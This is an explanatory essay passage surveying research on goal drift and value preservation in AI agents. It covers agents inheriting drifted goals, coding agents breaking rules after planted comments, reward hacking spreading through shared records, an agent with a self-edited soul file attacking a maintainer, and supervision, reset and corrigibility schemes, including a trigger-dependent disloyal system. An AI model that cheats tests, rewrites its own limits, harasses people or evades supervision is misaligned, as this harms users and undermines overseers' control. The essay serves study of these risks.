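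Drift is 0 when an agent fully adheres to its assigned goal and 1 when it completely abandons it. An agent assigned to pursue profit that has 70 percent of its budget in profit stocks and 30 percent in environmental ones has a drift of 0.3.

Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted, while newer models showed little or no drift. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had them continue it for ten more steps. The instructions were still to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the goal.

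In a harder version, the instructions told the agent to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini handled that phase and the next ten steps before a newer model took over. This time only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the goal and put new money into profit stocks, but they didn't sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. That looks more like pursuing the goal incompletely than adopting a new one. The wording of the instructions also mattered. In the simpler takeover test, GPT-5-mini kept fully to its goal only when the instructions said explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held.

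A model's record of its own actions can have a similar effect. When the researchers changed an agent's instructions partway through a run from maximising profit to minimising emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The context preserved a goal that the instructions had withdrawn.

Inherited drift was much weaker in a second setting, a simulated emergency room where agents prioritised a queue of patients. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over from a drifting GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues think the drift may have been weaker because the task was simpler. They ran each trading experiment ten times and each hospital experiment five times, with models from 2024 and 2025. The results therefore show that a model can inherit drift, but they don't measure how often current agents do.

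### Assigned goals and trained values

In the emergency room, agents were told to put insured patients first, and an agent counted as drifting if it prioritised the sickest. Many people would prefer the agent that drifted. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of conflict directly in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*.

Coding agents received 12 tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the rule required the agent to send out user records without anonymising them, under an authorised data agreement. In the paired experiment, the agent had to anonymise every record. Two other pairs set convenience and speed against security. In half of the runs, the code comments included arguments against the rule, some written as casual tips from a colleague and others as stern warnings about auditors.

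Without such comments, GPT-5 mini always obeyed the rule to leave records identifiable, but with them it broke the rule almost every time. When the rule favoured speed over security checks and the comments opposed it, the model broke the rule more often from task to task, and did so in all ten runs by the ninth task. Haiku 4.5 also abandoned rules against privacy and, in one of the two security experiments, against security. Neither model drifted much when the rule favoured privacy or security.

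This is drift from the rule, but it looks more like goal preservation if the goals are the values that training gave the models, since the models dropped an instruction that conflicted with those values. But GPT-5 mini had followed the privacy-limiting rule perfectly until the comments appeared, so its trained values alone can't explain the change. The comments also gave it new information. If auditors really had objected to identifiable records, the rule might no longer have been lawful, and a conscientious engineer might have stopped following it too. In that case the model's beliefs changed while its goals stayed the same, as with the weather reporter that stops trusting a jammed wind gauge.

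The experiments can't separate these explanations. Repeating the experiments with values unrelated to safety, such as readable code against fast code, would help, but Saebo and colleagues had not yet tried this. The third model, Grok Code Fast 1, doesn't fit the idea that safety values always take priority. Under pressure it broke the rule that protected privacy, and it told the user that it was exporting records without anonymising them.

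Stable values wouldn't protect an agent from this kind of influence. Anyone who can add comments to the code can invent a security problem, and an agent that cares about security may disobey a legitimate instruction because of it.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also influence one another without arguing for anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway.

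Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The teams and the agents working alone did not have quite the same instructions, although Vaid writes that the weights and instructions were unchanged. The team instructions also said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and in a separate experiment that sentence led 30 of 68 agents to cheat on their own. Another experiment shows the effect of the cheat itself more clearly. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised the rate of cheating from 44 to 96 percent.

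Agents seem to have treated the label partly as permission. When the record also included an audit reversing the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 percent. But agents could still see in the record that the cheat worked and that every honest program had failed, which may be why rejection gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

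Much of the effect depended on staying in the same conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39 percent cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent if it hadn't. The agents may have wanted their work accepted from the start, in which case the record changed their view of what the system would accept without giving them a new goal.

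Training still affects how a model reacts to such a record. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test.

### Simulated societies with little drift

Values changed much less in Atif, Saha and Choudhury's study of simulated societies, *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026). The researchers created about 1,200 personas from answers to the World Values Survey and had them discuss subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, a summary went into the persona's memory, along with the conversation's likely effect on the persona's values. An AI judge then compared the values each persona expressed in its first two conversations with those it expressed over its whole history.

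| Model | Expressed its assigned values at the start | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

The low drift is less reassuring because most personas never expressed the values they were supposed to keep (first column). Much of what stayed stable was therefore something else, possibly the model's own habits. The final mix of values was also far from the assigned one. The researchers had assigned 10.3 percent of personas a combination of traditional values and a focus on survival, but by the end the judge put between 18 and 39 percent in that group, depending on the model.

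The measure probably understates change as well. A persona had about six conversations on average, and its whole history includes the first two, which dilutes any later shift. The personas also only talked, with no money to invest and no test to pass, so they had no incentive to give up their values. The study is good evidence that repeated discussion alone need not greatly change the values a model expresses, but it doesn't show what happens under the pressures in the other experiments.

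### Agents that edit their own files

An agent's notes can outlast the conversation in which it wrote them. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed an agent with an unrelated cause, such as whale welfare, in a team working on software. Other agents sometimes took up the cause and wrote it into their memory files, where it could survive after their context was deleted. Harmful causes spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in the instructions stopped nearly all the spread.

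Some AI agents can edit the text that describes their persona. OpenClaw, a program for running agents, keeps an agent's persona and limits in a file called SOUL.md and its long-term memories in another file. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that OpenClaw puts these files into the model's context on every turn, and that agents can change their own configuration.

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for the programming library matplotlib. Shambaugh later printed the agent's soul file in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on The Shamblog. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down and an invitation to update the file as it learned who it was. The person who ran the agent claimed to have given it very little guidance and didn't know when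 the line about not standing down had entered the file.

Shambaugh thinks it is 75 percent likely that the agent wrote the attack without direction. He leaves open how much of its soul file the agent had written itself, but he suspects a mixture of human and AI writing, because some lines contain human-looking spelling mistakes and others read like AI text. Outsiders can't settle the question without a log of the edits. The operator had also switched the agent between models from several companies, so the weights behind the agent changed while the soul file stayed with it.

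*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a later study in which the researchers denied agents permission to write to their own soul files, to prevent this sort of drift.

In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) recorded the edits that agents made to their own profiles. The 25 agents all ran the same version of Claude Haiku 4.5 in a simulated world where water was scarce. Each had a fixed original profile and a copy that it could revise once it had collected enough important memories. Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. The largest group was 27 boundaries about self-deception, including "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

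In these cases, agents clearly rewrote their stated values while the weights stayed fixed. But Ng and colleagues warn that a revised profile doesn't show that an agent's values or actions have changed. The agents were prompted to compare their old and current selves, which may have suggested that they should find a difference.

### Storing the context with the weights

If the context can change an agent's behaviour, developers might store it with the weights and protect both with an error-correcting code. If they also saved the agent's software, the responses from outside tools and any random choices, and made the arithmetic repeatable, they could rerun an episode and get the same actions.

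To learn whether a particular note caused an agent to depart from its task, developers can neutralise the note and replay the rest of the run. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that this may take an extra run for every note the agent consulted at each action, which is too slow for a live service. It proposes a model that estimates each note's influence in a single step instead. Both methods require someone to decide what counts as a departure.

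Copying a context exactly doesn't show whether it will leave an agent's goals intact. GPT-4o-mini's trading record accurately described what it had done, so an error-correcting code would have found nothing to repair. Storing the record perfectly would only ensure that the next model read the same record and had the same chance of inheriting the drift. Developers can't reliably screen such records in advance because they have no reliable test of how a record will affect an agent's goals, just as they have none for changes to the weights. They could restrict an agent to contexts they had already tried, but then it couldn't respond to anything new.

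Restoring only part of the context may not be enough either. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, changed an agent's self-description from careful to quick and decisive, and let it build up memories of users who liked fast, confident answers. Tallam then restored the careful description but kept the memories. On a measure of decisiveness, the agent had scored 2.0 at the start and 7.0 after the change. With the old description back, it scored 5.4, so the share of the shift that remained was

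(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment used one small model, five test tasks and an AI judge, so the exact figure means little. But the self-description was identical to the original, so checking it alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour. Deleting the memories too would presumably have made the agent careful again, but it would have lost everything it had learned about its users.

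## Using a preserved original to correct a learning system

Resetting an AI to its original state removes any drift, but also everything the AI has learned. Developers can avoid this choice by storing one copy of the original while other copies learn in use, then occasionally running the stored copy to judge what the others have become. This is the strongest argument for exact copying, and Forethought works it out in detail. Its plan gives as little power as possible to systems that have acted and learned for a long time, and as much as possible to systems that have hardly changed.

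### Judges, resets and supervisors

In this plan, an institution stores its goal as one or more minds. If the goal is to preserve democracy, the stored mind could be an AI that has talked at length with the founders about what they mean by democracy and how it applies to borderline cases. When an unclear case comes up, the institution restarts the AI from its stored state, explains the situation and asks for a ruling. A mind has an advantage over a file of written values because it already has its own way of interpreting those values.

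Other copies do the daily work, and the institution resets them to a well-tested state as often as their jobs allow. Suppose each month of learning has a 1 percent chance of changing a system's goals. After 10,000 months without a reset, the system would almost certainly have drifted. With a reset every month, the chance that it has drifted never exceeds about 1 percent at any given moment, because each month starts from the original. The system would still have the wrong goals in about a hundred of those months, and in any of them it might do something irreversible, such as disabling the resets.

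Systems that have changed less therefore supervise and test those that have changed more. When a job such as research requires a system to think about a subject for a long time, Forethought suggests having copies that have spent much less time on the subject approve every new insight or design. These supervisors may not be able to tell whether each step is right, but they could still block a catastrophic one. If the material corrupts some supervisors too, a few that remain unaffected can raise the alarm, and the institution can reset them all.

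The institution also has to decide what supervisors should check. They could compare each working system's values with the original ones, but small differences might build up in different places. For complex goals, Forethought leans towards a central group of judges. Supervisors would then check whether a working system can predict the judges' rulings and is motivated to follow them. The first check has a clear right answer, because supervisors can ask the judges. But a mistake by the judges affects everyone.

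Supervisors can test a system in simulated crises, but they can't simulate everything. Suppose someone publishes a huge number that is the product of two primes, and nobody can work out the primes. A disloyal system could behave well until it saw the correct primes, which it could check by multiplying them. The supervisors couldn't produce this input for a test. Forethought proposes extra supervision whenever an input is unprecedented, as well as tools that examine the system's internal computations. It thinks an institution willing to pay for sufficiently transparent AI could probably develop it.

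### A judge faces a new technology

Suppose that, 300 years after the founders stored a judge to protect democracy, someone invents a program that predicts how each citizen would vote and casts the vote for them. Citizens can overrule the program but rarely do. A city wants to know whether an election held this way is democratic.

The judge has never heard of anything like this, so it has to learn how accurate the program is, who maintains it and how elections worked before. Someone has to choose what to tell it. One summary might open with the facts that only a fifth of citizens used to vote and that the program matches citizens' own choices 98 percent of the time. Another might open with the facts that a single company trains the program and that most people never look at the votes cast in their name. Both summaries could include the same facts in a different order.

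Forethought gives three signs that a system may have drifted after learning something new.

1. **It contradicts clearly stated values.** If the judge concludes that the company should choose the government, any sensible person who has read the founders' instructions will see the contradiction.

2. **An earlier version rejects a faithful summary of its view.** Suppose the informed judge would let the program vote even for citizens who have asked it not to. A fresh copy that hears this may be confident that the judge has broken a rule it never wanted broken. The institution can assign limited AI systems to search for accurate summaries that provoke this reaction.

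3. **Its conclusion depends on things that should be irrelevant, by its own standards.** The institution can start 100 copies of the judge and present the arguments to half of them in the reverse order. If 80 percent approve the program after one order and 30 percent after the other, the ruling depends largely on whoever arranged the arguments.

The second sign can cause false alarms. A doctor from 1800 who heard that surgeons take organs from people whose hearts are still beating would probably call it murder. The summary would be faithful, but the doctor would know nothing about brain death or ventilators. Enough explanation might change the doctor's mind, but the doctor would then no longer be the uninformed judge that the test requires.

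An argument can also mislead the judge without producing any of the signs. It might persuade every copy, whatever order they heard it in, and lead to a conclusion that sounds acceptable to a fresh copy and doesn't plainly contradict the founders. Resets also don't help if the fault was there from the start. An agent like the one that ran past the coin in CoinRun would still run past it after every reset.

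Taking a vote among copies works for random drift, as it does for flipped bits. If five copies each have an independent 10 percent chance of judging wrongly, the majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But if an argument has a 60 percent chance of misleading each copy, adding copies makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The majority is wrong about 68 percent of the time with five copies and about 98 percent of the time with 101.

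Error-correcting codes can ensure that all 100 copies of the judge start out exactly as the founders left them, which no human court could do after 300 years. But the copies disagree because they have read different summaries, and the codes will preserve each copy's conclusion equally well. Forethought suggests letting the copies discuss which summaries are appropriate, which it says could remove a lot of the arbitrariness but may not remove all of it.

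### Avoiding the question

If copies keep disagreeing, or supervisors keep finding that informed judges have gone wrong, a cautious institution can stop investigating and choose an option that is probably not the best but certainly not catastrophic, such as banning the voting program. It can also build weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep other systems from encountering it. Forethought thinks technological progress alone is unlikely to cause drift, so avoiding certain philosophical ideas might prevent it without halting technology.

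Correcting a learning system against a preserved original could keep its values stable even if further thought would have shown that they were incoherent. If a slave-owning state in 1700 had stored its judges and shielded them from anything that made them disagree, it might have filtered out the arguments against slavery. Forethought acknowledges that its methods can block changes that come from learning and reflection, and it hopes many people would want such changes. It describes what an institution could do without recommending it.

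The paper also says that frequently resetting a human mind to an earlier state, or putting it through some of the proposed tests, would raise severe ethical problems. AI systems may be moral patients too, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. The paper doesn't settle whether an institution that used these methods would be a moral catastrophe. It suggests that people might be able to design minds that resets don't harm, and notes that unscrupulous institutions could use the methods anyway.

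### Short-lived reasoners who pass messages

One way to limit what a judge learns is to give it only a small part of each problem. Paul Christiano proposed building capable AI systems this way. A reasoner with a hard question splits it into easier ones, passes them to other reasoners in short messages and combines the answers. Because each reasoner sees so little, a single message is less likely to corrupt it.

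Wei Dai questioned this in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). Dai argued that people know more than they can explain, and often can't use that knowledge unless they see a whole problem. A translator who gets a sentence in fragments loses much of their feel for the language. A reasoner who gets a moral question in fragments may likewise become literal-minded and misunderstand what the asker wanted. The system could try to learn this from people outside, but showing them large pieces of text risks corrupting them, and showing them only small pieces keeps them from using much of what they know.

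Breaking up the work also means that the whole system can have the wrong goals even if each reasoner has the right ones. Christiano accepted this in the discussion below the post, writing that "a giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned". He hoped to show that each step of combining reasoners preserved their good intentions, but said that this argument wasn't trivial. He granted that even if it succeeded, whether drift could be avoided during deliberation would remain an open question.

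Suppose the question about the voting program goes to a thousand fresh reasoners in turn, each working for an hour. One wrongly writes in its answer that correctly predicting someone's vote is morally the same as getting their consent. The next reasoner treats this as settled and builds on it. Every reasoner starts from the original weights and none runs long enough to change much, but the error persists in the messages passed between them. This resembles the case of the trading agents that inherited a drifting predecessor's record. If the institution deleted the messages, the reasoners would have to start over.

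### Christiano's basin of attraction

Perhaps an AI could notice and repair its own drift. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Christiano calls an agent corrigible if it helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control. An agent normally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so a small error in them persists or grows. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it understands those preferences imperfectly. It knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better.

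If this is right, many slightly different starting points lead to the same place, a pattern Christiano calls a basin of attraction. Developers wouldn't have to get an AI's values exactly right, only close enough for it to want correction. Christiano compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam. If such a system drifts a little as it becomes more capable, it should try to correct the drift, as long as it is still corrigible.

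An agent might accept correction only because it thinks this serves the long-term values it shares with its overseer. If its values actually differ even slightly from the overseer's, it may have a reason to resist. Christiano's agent instead accepts correction because the overseer currently wants it to.

Dai tested the idea with the example of an AI that is told to "make some money" and secretly hacks a bank, not realising that its user would object. Christiano counted this as a lack of competence, which the user could still correct. The AI would be incorrigible if it kept the hack secret because it knew that the user would otherwise stop it. Both AIs would do the same thing, so an observer could tell them apart only by knowing why each kept the hack secret.

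Christiano called his argument informal and simplified. He acknowledged that some small changes to a mind could still push it out of the ravine, and that an AI that learns corrigibility through training may fail to apply it in unfamiliar situations.

### Goertzel's goals that regenerate

A self-repairing agent could also aim to restore its own earlier goals. In *Goals That Grow Back* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asks what would happen if someone deleted the sentence that states an AI's goal. If the sentence was in a chatbot's prompt, usually nothing would restore the goal, and the chatbot would stop pursuing it. A person's honesty, by contrast, is spread through their habits, memories and relationships, and would probably grow back from these. Goertzel says that a system possesses a goal only if its normal operation would regenerate the goal, including the goal's control over what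 the system does.

He imagines a dial that measures how far the system is from holding its goal securely. He defines a system as possessing its goal if normal operation turns the dial back towards zero and damage turns it up only in proportion to the size of the damage, so that small damage can't have a huge effect.

For a simple example, suppose each change to the system adds one point to the dial, and repair then removes a fifth of the total. If xₙ is the reading after the n-th repair, then

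xₙ₊₁ = 0.8(xₙ + 1)

The reading approaches 4 but never exceeds it, however many changes there are. If each repair removed only a fixed half point, the reading would rise by half a point with every change, without limit. Goertzel's general result has the same form. Many small changes are harmless if repair keeps up with them and disastrous if it doesn't, though each change may look the same in either case.

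Goertzel concludes that a system needs both a checkpoint that vets deliberate changes and a network of memories from which its goals can regrow. The network repairs the gradual damage done by forgetting and quiet tampering, while the checkpoint blocks any single deliberate change large enough to destroy the goals. He also wants the checkpoint to refuse a change while the system is still recovering from an earlier one. An attacker could destroy a goal without altering it directly, by depriving the repair process of computing time, so he wants the system to guarantee that process a minimum amount.

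Goertzel proposes a design for his own software in which a set of rules rebuilds a missing goal from the memories behind it. The rules may fire in different orders, so the designer has to check that every order restores the same goal. If two orders restore different goals, Goertzel says, the system never had one definite goal.

This design is close to an error-correcting code, with memories and habits as the redundant copies, and it shares a code's limitation. A reader pointed out in a comment that the dial measures distance from the current goal, not whether a departure is damage or a justified revision. If developers find that a goal is wrong and remove it, the system may treat the removal as damage and restore the goal. Goertzel doesn't want goals to stay fixed forever, and his checkpoint allows changes that the system can absorb, but it doesn't assess whether they are good.

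| | Hamming's decoder | Corrigible agent | Regenerating goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restores | The nearest codeword | What the overseer wants | The system's earlier goal |
| How much damage it can repair | One flip in seven bits, by proof | Unknown | Measurable in principle |
| What does the repair | A separate decoder | The agent itself | The system's own memories and rules |
| What happens to a deliberate change | Kept if it goes through the encoder | Kept if the overseer wants it | Possibly undone |

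A corrigible agent comes closest to solving the original problem, because it can learn without treating every change as damage. But the part that does the repairs can also drift. And because the agent follows its overseer, it preserves good goals only if the overseer has them. If the overseer's values get worse over a thousand years, even a perfectly corrigible agent will contribute to the decline.

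### Looking for a basin

Goertzel proposes copying a system into a sandbox and damaging it in controlled ways, for example by deleting the statement of a goal, erasing related memories or cutting the links between the goal and the system's decisions. Researchers would measure how long the goal took to return after each amount of damage. They could then use the results from some kinds of damage to predict how the system would recover from others, and test the predictions. Goertzel says the experiments are possible on his current software but have not yet been done.

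Recovery alone would be weak evidence that a system has a basin around good goals. The language models that quickly returned to safe behaviour after unsafe training had counterparts that quickly returned to misaligned behaviour. Researchers would have to show that systems with slightly wrong goals move towards the right ones, and that systems with the right goals keep them. To test this for corrigibility, they could give models small known faults, have each model help train its successor, and measure whether the faults shrink over many generations. They would also need to measure each fault independently, because a model could learn to hide a fault instead of repairing it.

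Little such evidence exists so far. The researcher Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, and he also expects a basin of attraction around it. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed from the proposal.

Even a successful experiment might not settle the matter. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares the developers of a corrigible AI to people who can test a new cargo ship only on a lake. They can find and fix leaks there, but to know whether the ship will survive a storm at sea after ten years of wear, they need a theory of waves, salt and metal fatigue. Similarly, an AI that passes every test today may later run large research projects, redesign itself and think hard about what it wants. A desire it never considered because it seemed out of reach might then start to affect what it does.

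The essay argues that a well-meaning AI wouldn't help much here. It could report the faults it noticed, but both it and its developers would be guessing about what it will become. If developers trained against a visible fault, they could remove the symptom and leave the cause. The essay concludes that this path is almost certain to fail. That estimate comes from imagining many faults that tests would miss and judging how plausible they are, a method the essay admits could exaggerate the danger. The argument gives good reason not to rely on tests under easy conditions, but it doesn't establish how likely the hidden faults are.

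### Landry's argument that correction must fail

Forrest Landry makes a much stronger claim, which is that no combination of correction methods can keep a self-sustaining AI safe in the long run. Remmelt Ellen, the critic who disputed Shulman's argument about space probes, has relayed and defended it. In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. Any method of alignment has to take in signals, compare them with some internal reference and act to correct the difference, so it is a form of error correction.
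2. Sensors and computers are limited, so correction can cover only some of a complex system's effects on its surroundings.
3. Among the effects it misses, those that help the system's parts survive and multiply become more common.
4. In the long run this selection overpowers the correction, and the system changes the world to suit its own physical needs instead of human ones.

The first step, which Landry presents as undeniable, is right in a loose sense. Supervisors compare a changed system with the original, and a corrigible agent compares its actions with what its overseer wants. But calling these comparisons error correction doesn't make them codes in Shannon's sense, so the proven limits of codes don't automatically apply to them. In Shulman's view, codes only have to keep the evaluating programs intact. Success then depends on how good those evaluators are, which the first step doesn't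 settle.

Ellen argues for the second step, and it is true, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. A thermostat can't track the movement of every air molecule in a room, yet it can keep the room at 20 degrees. Landry would have to show that some of the effects that escape control are harmful and can't be brought under control later.

The third step requires differences that the system's parts can pass on. Exact copying removes these differences from the stored programs, as Yudkowsky argued about selection, but learning introduces new ones. Forethought expects this variation to be small. It thinks resets would reduce it further and testing would reveal any self-replicating fault. Ellen answers that removing the harmful variants people can detect leaves more room for those they can't. This is a serious objection, and it applies to any institution that keeps whatever passes its tests.

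Ellen and Landry mostly assert the fourth step. Critics have replied that selection pressure is real but can be resisted. For example, most Hindus in India have refused to eat cattle for many centuries, although the meat would be useful. Ellen objects that this is a very short time in evolutionary terms, and that humans and cows need much the same environment while humans and machines don't. The example shows that a society can forgo an advantage for centuries, but not that machines would restrain themselves for millions of years. To show that resistance must eventually fail, Landry would need an estimate of how fast selection works compared with correction.

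Landry also thinks a small instruction to switch to making happy lives would have no more effect on one of Shulman's probes than one person shouting orders in a hall where 100,000 others are shouting. That depends on the probe's design. One line can stop an ordinary program of any length, but an instruction might well have little effect on a network that has learned to value spreading for its own sake. Ellen adds that one group could launch probes that mutate freely and outcompete the careful ones, though he asks in passing whether mutation would really give them an advantage.

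Irreversible failure is almost certain in the long run if every century carries the same nonzero risk, but not if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk is 1 percent in the first century and halves every century after that, the total risk never exceeds 2 percent, even over a billion years. For the risk to keep halving, the supervisors would have to improve faster than the systems they supervise become harder to understand. Landry gives no reason to think this is impossible, though Forethought's plan doesn't guarantee it.
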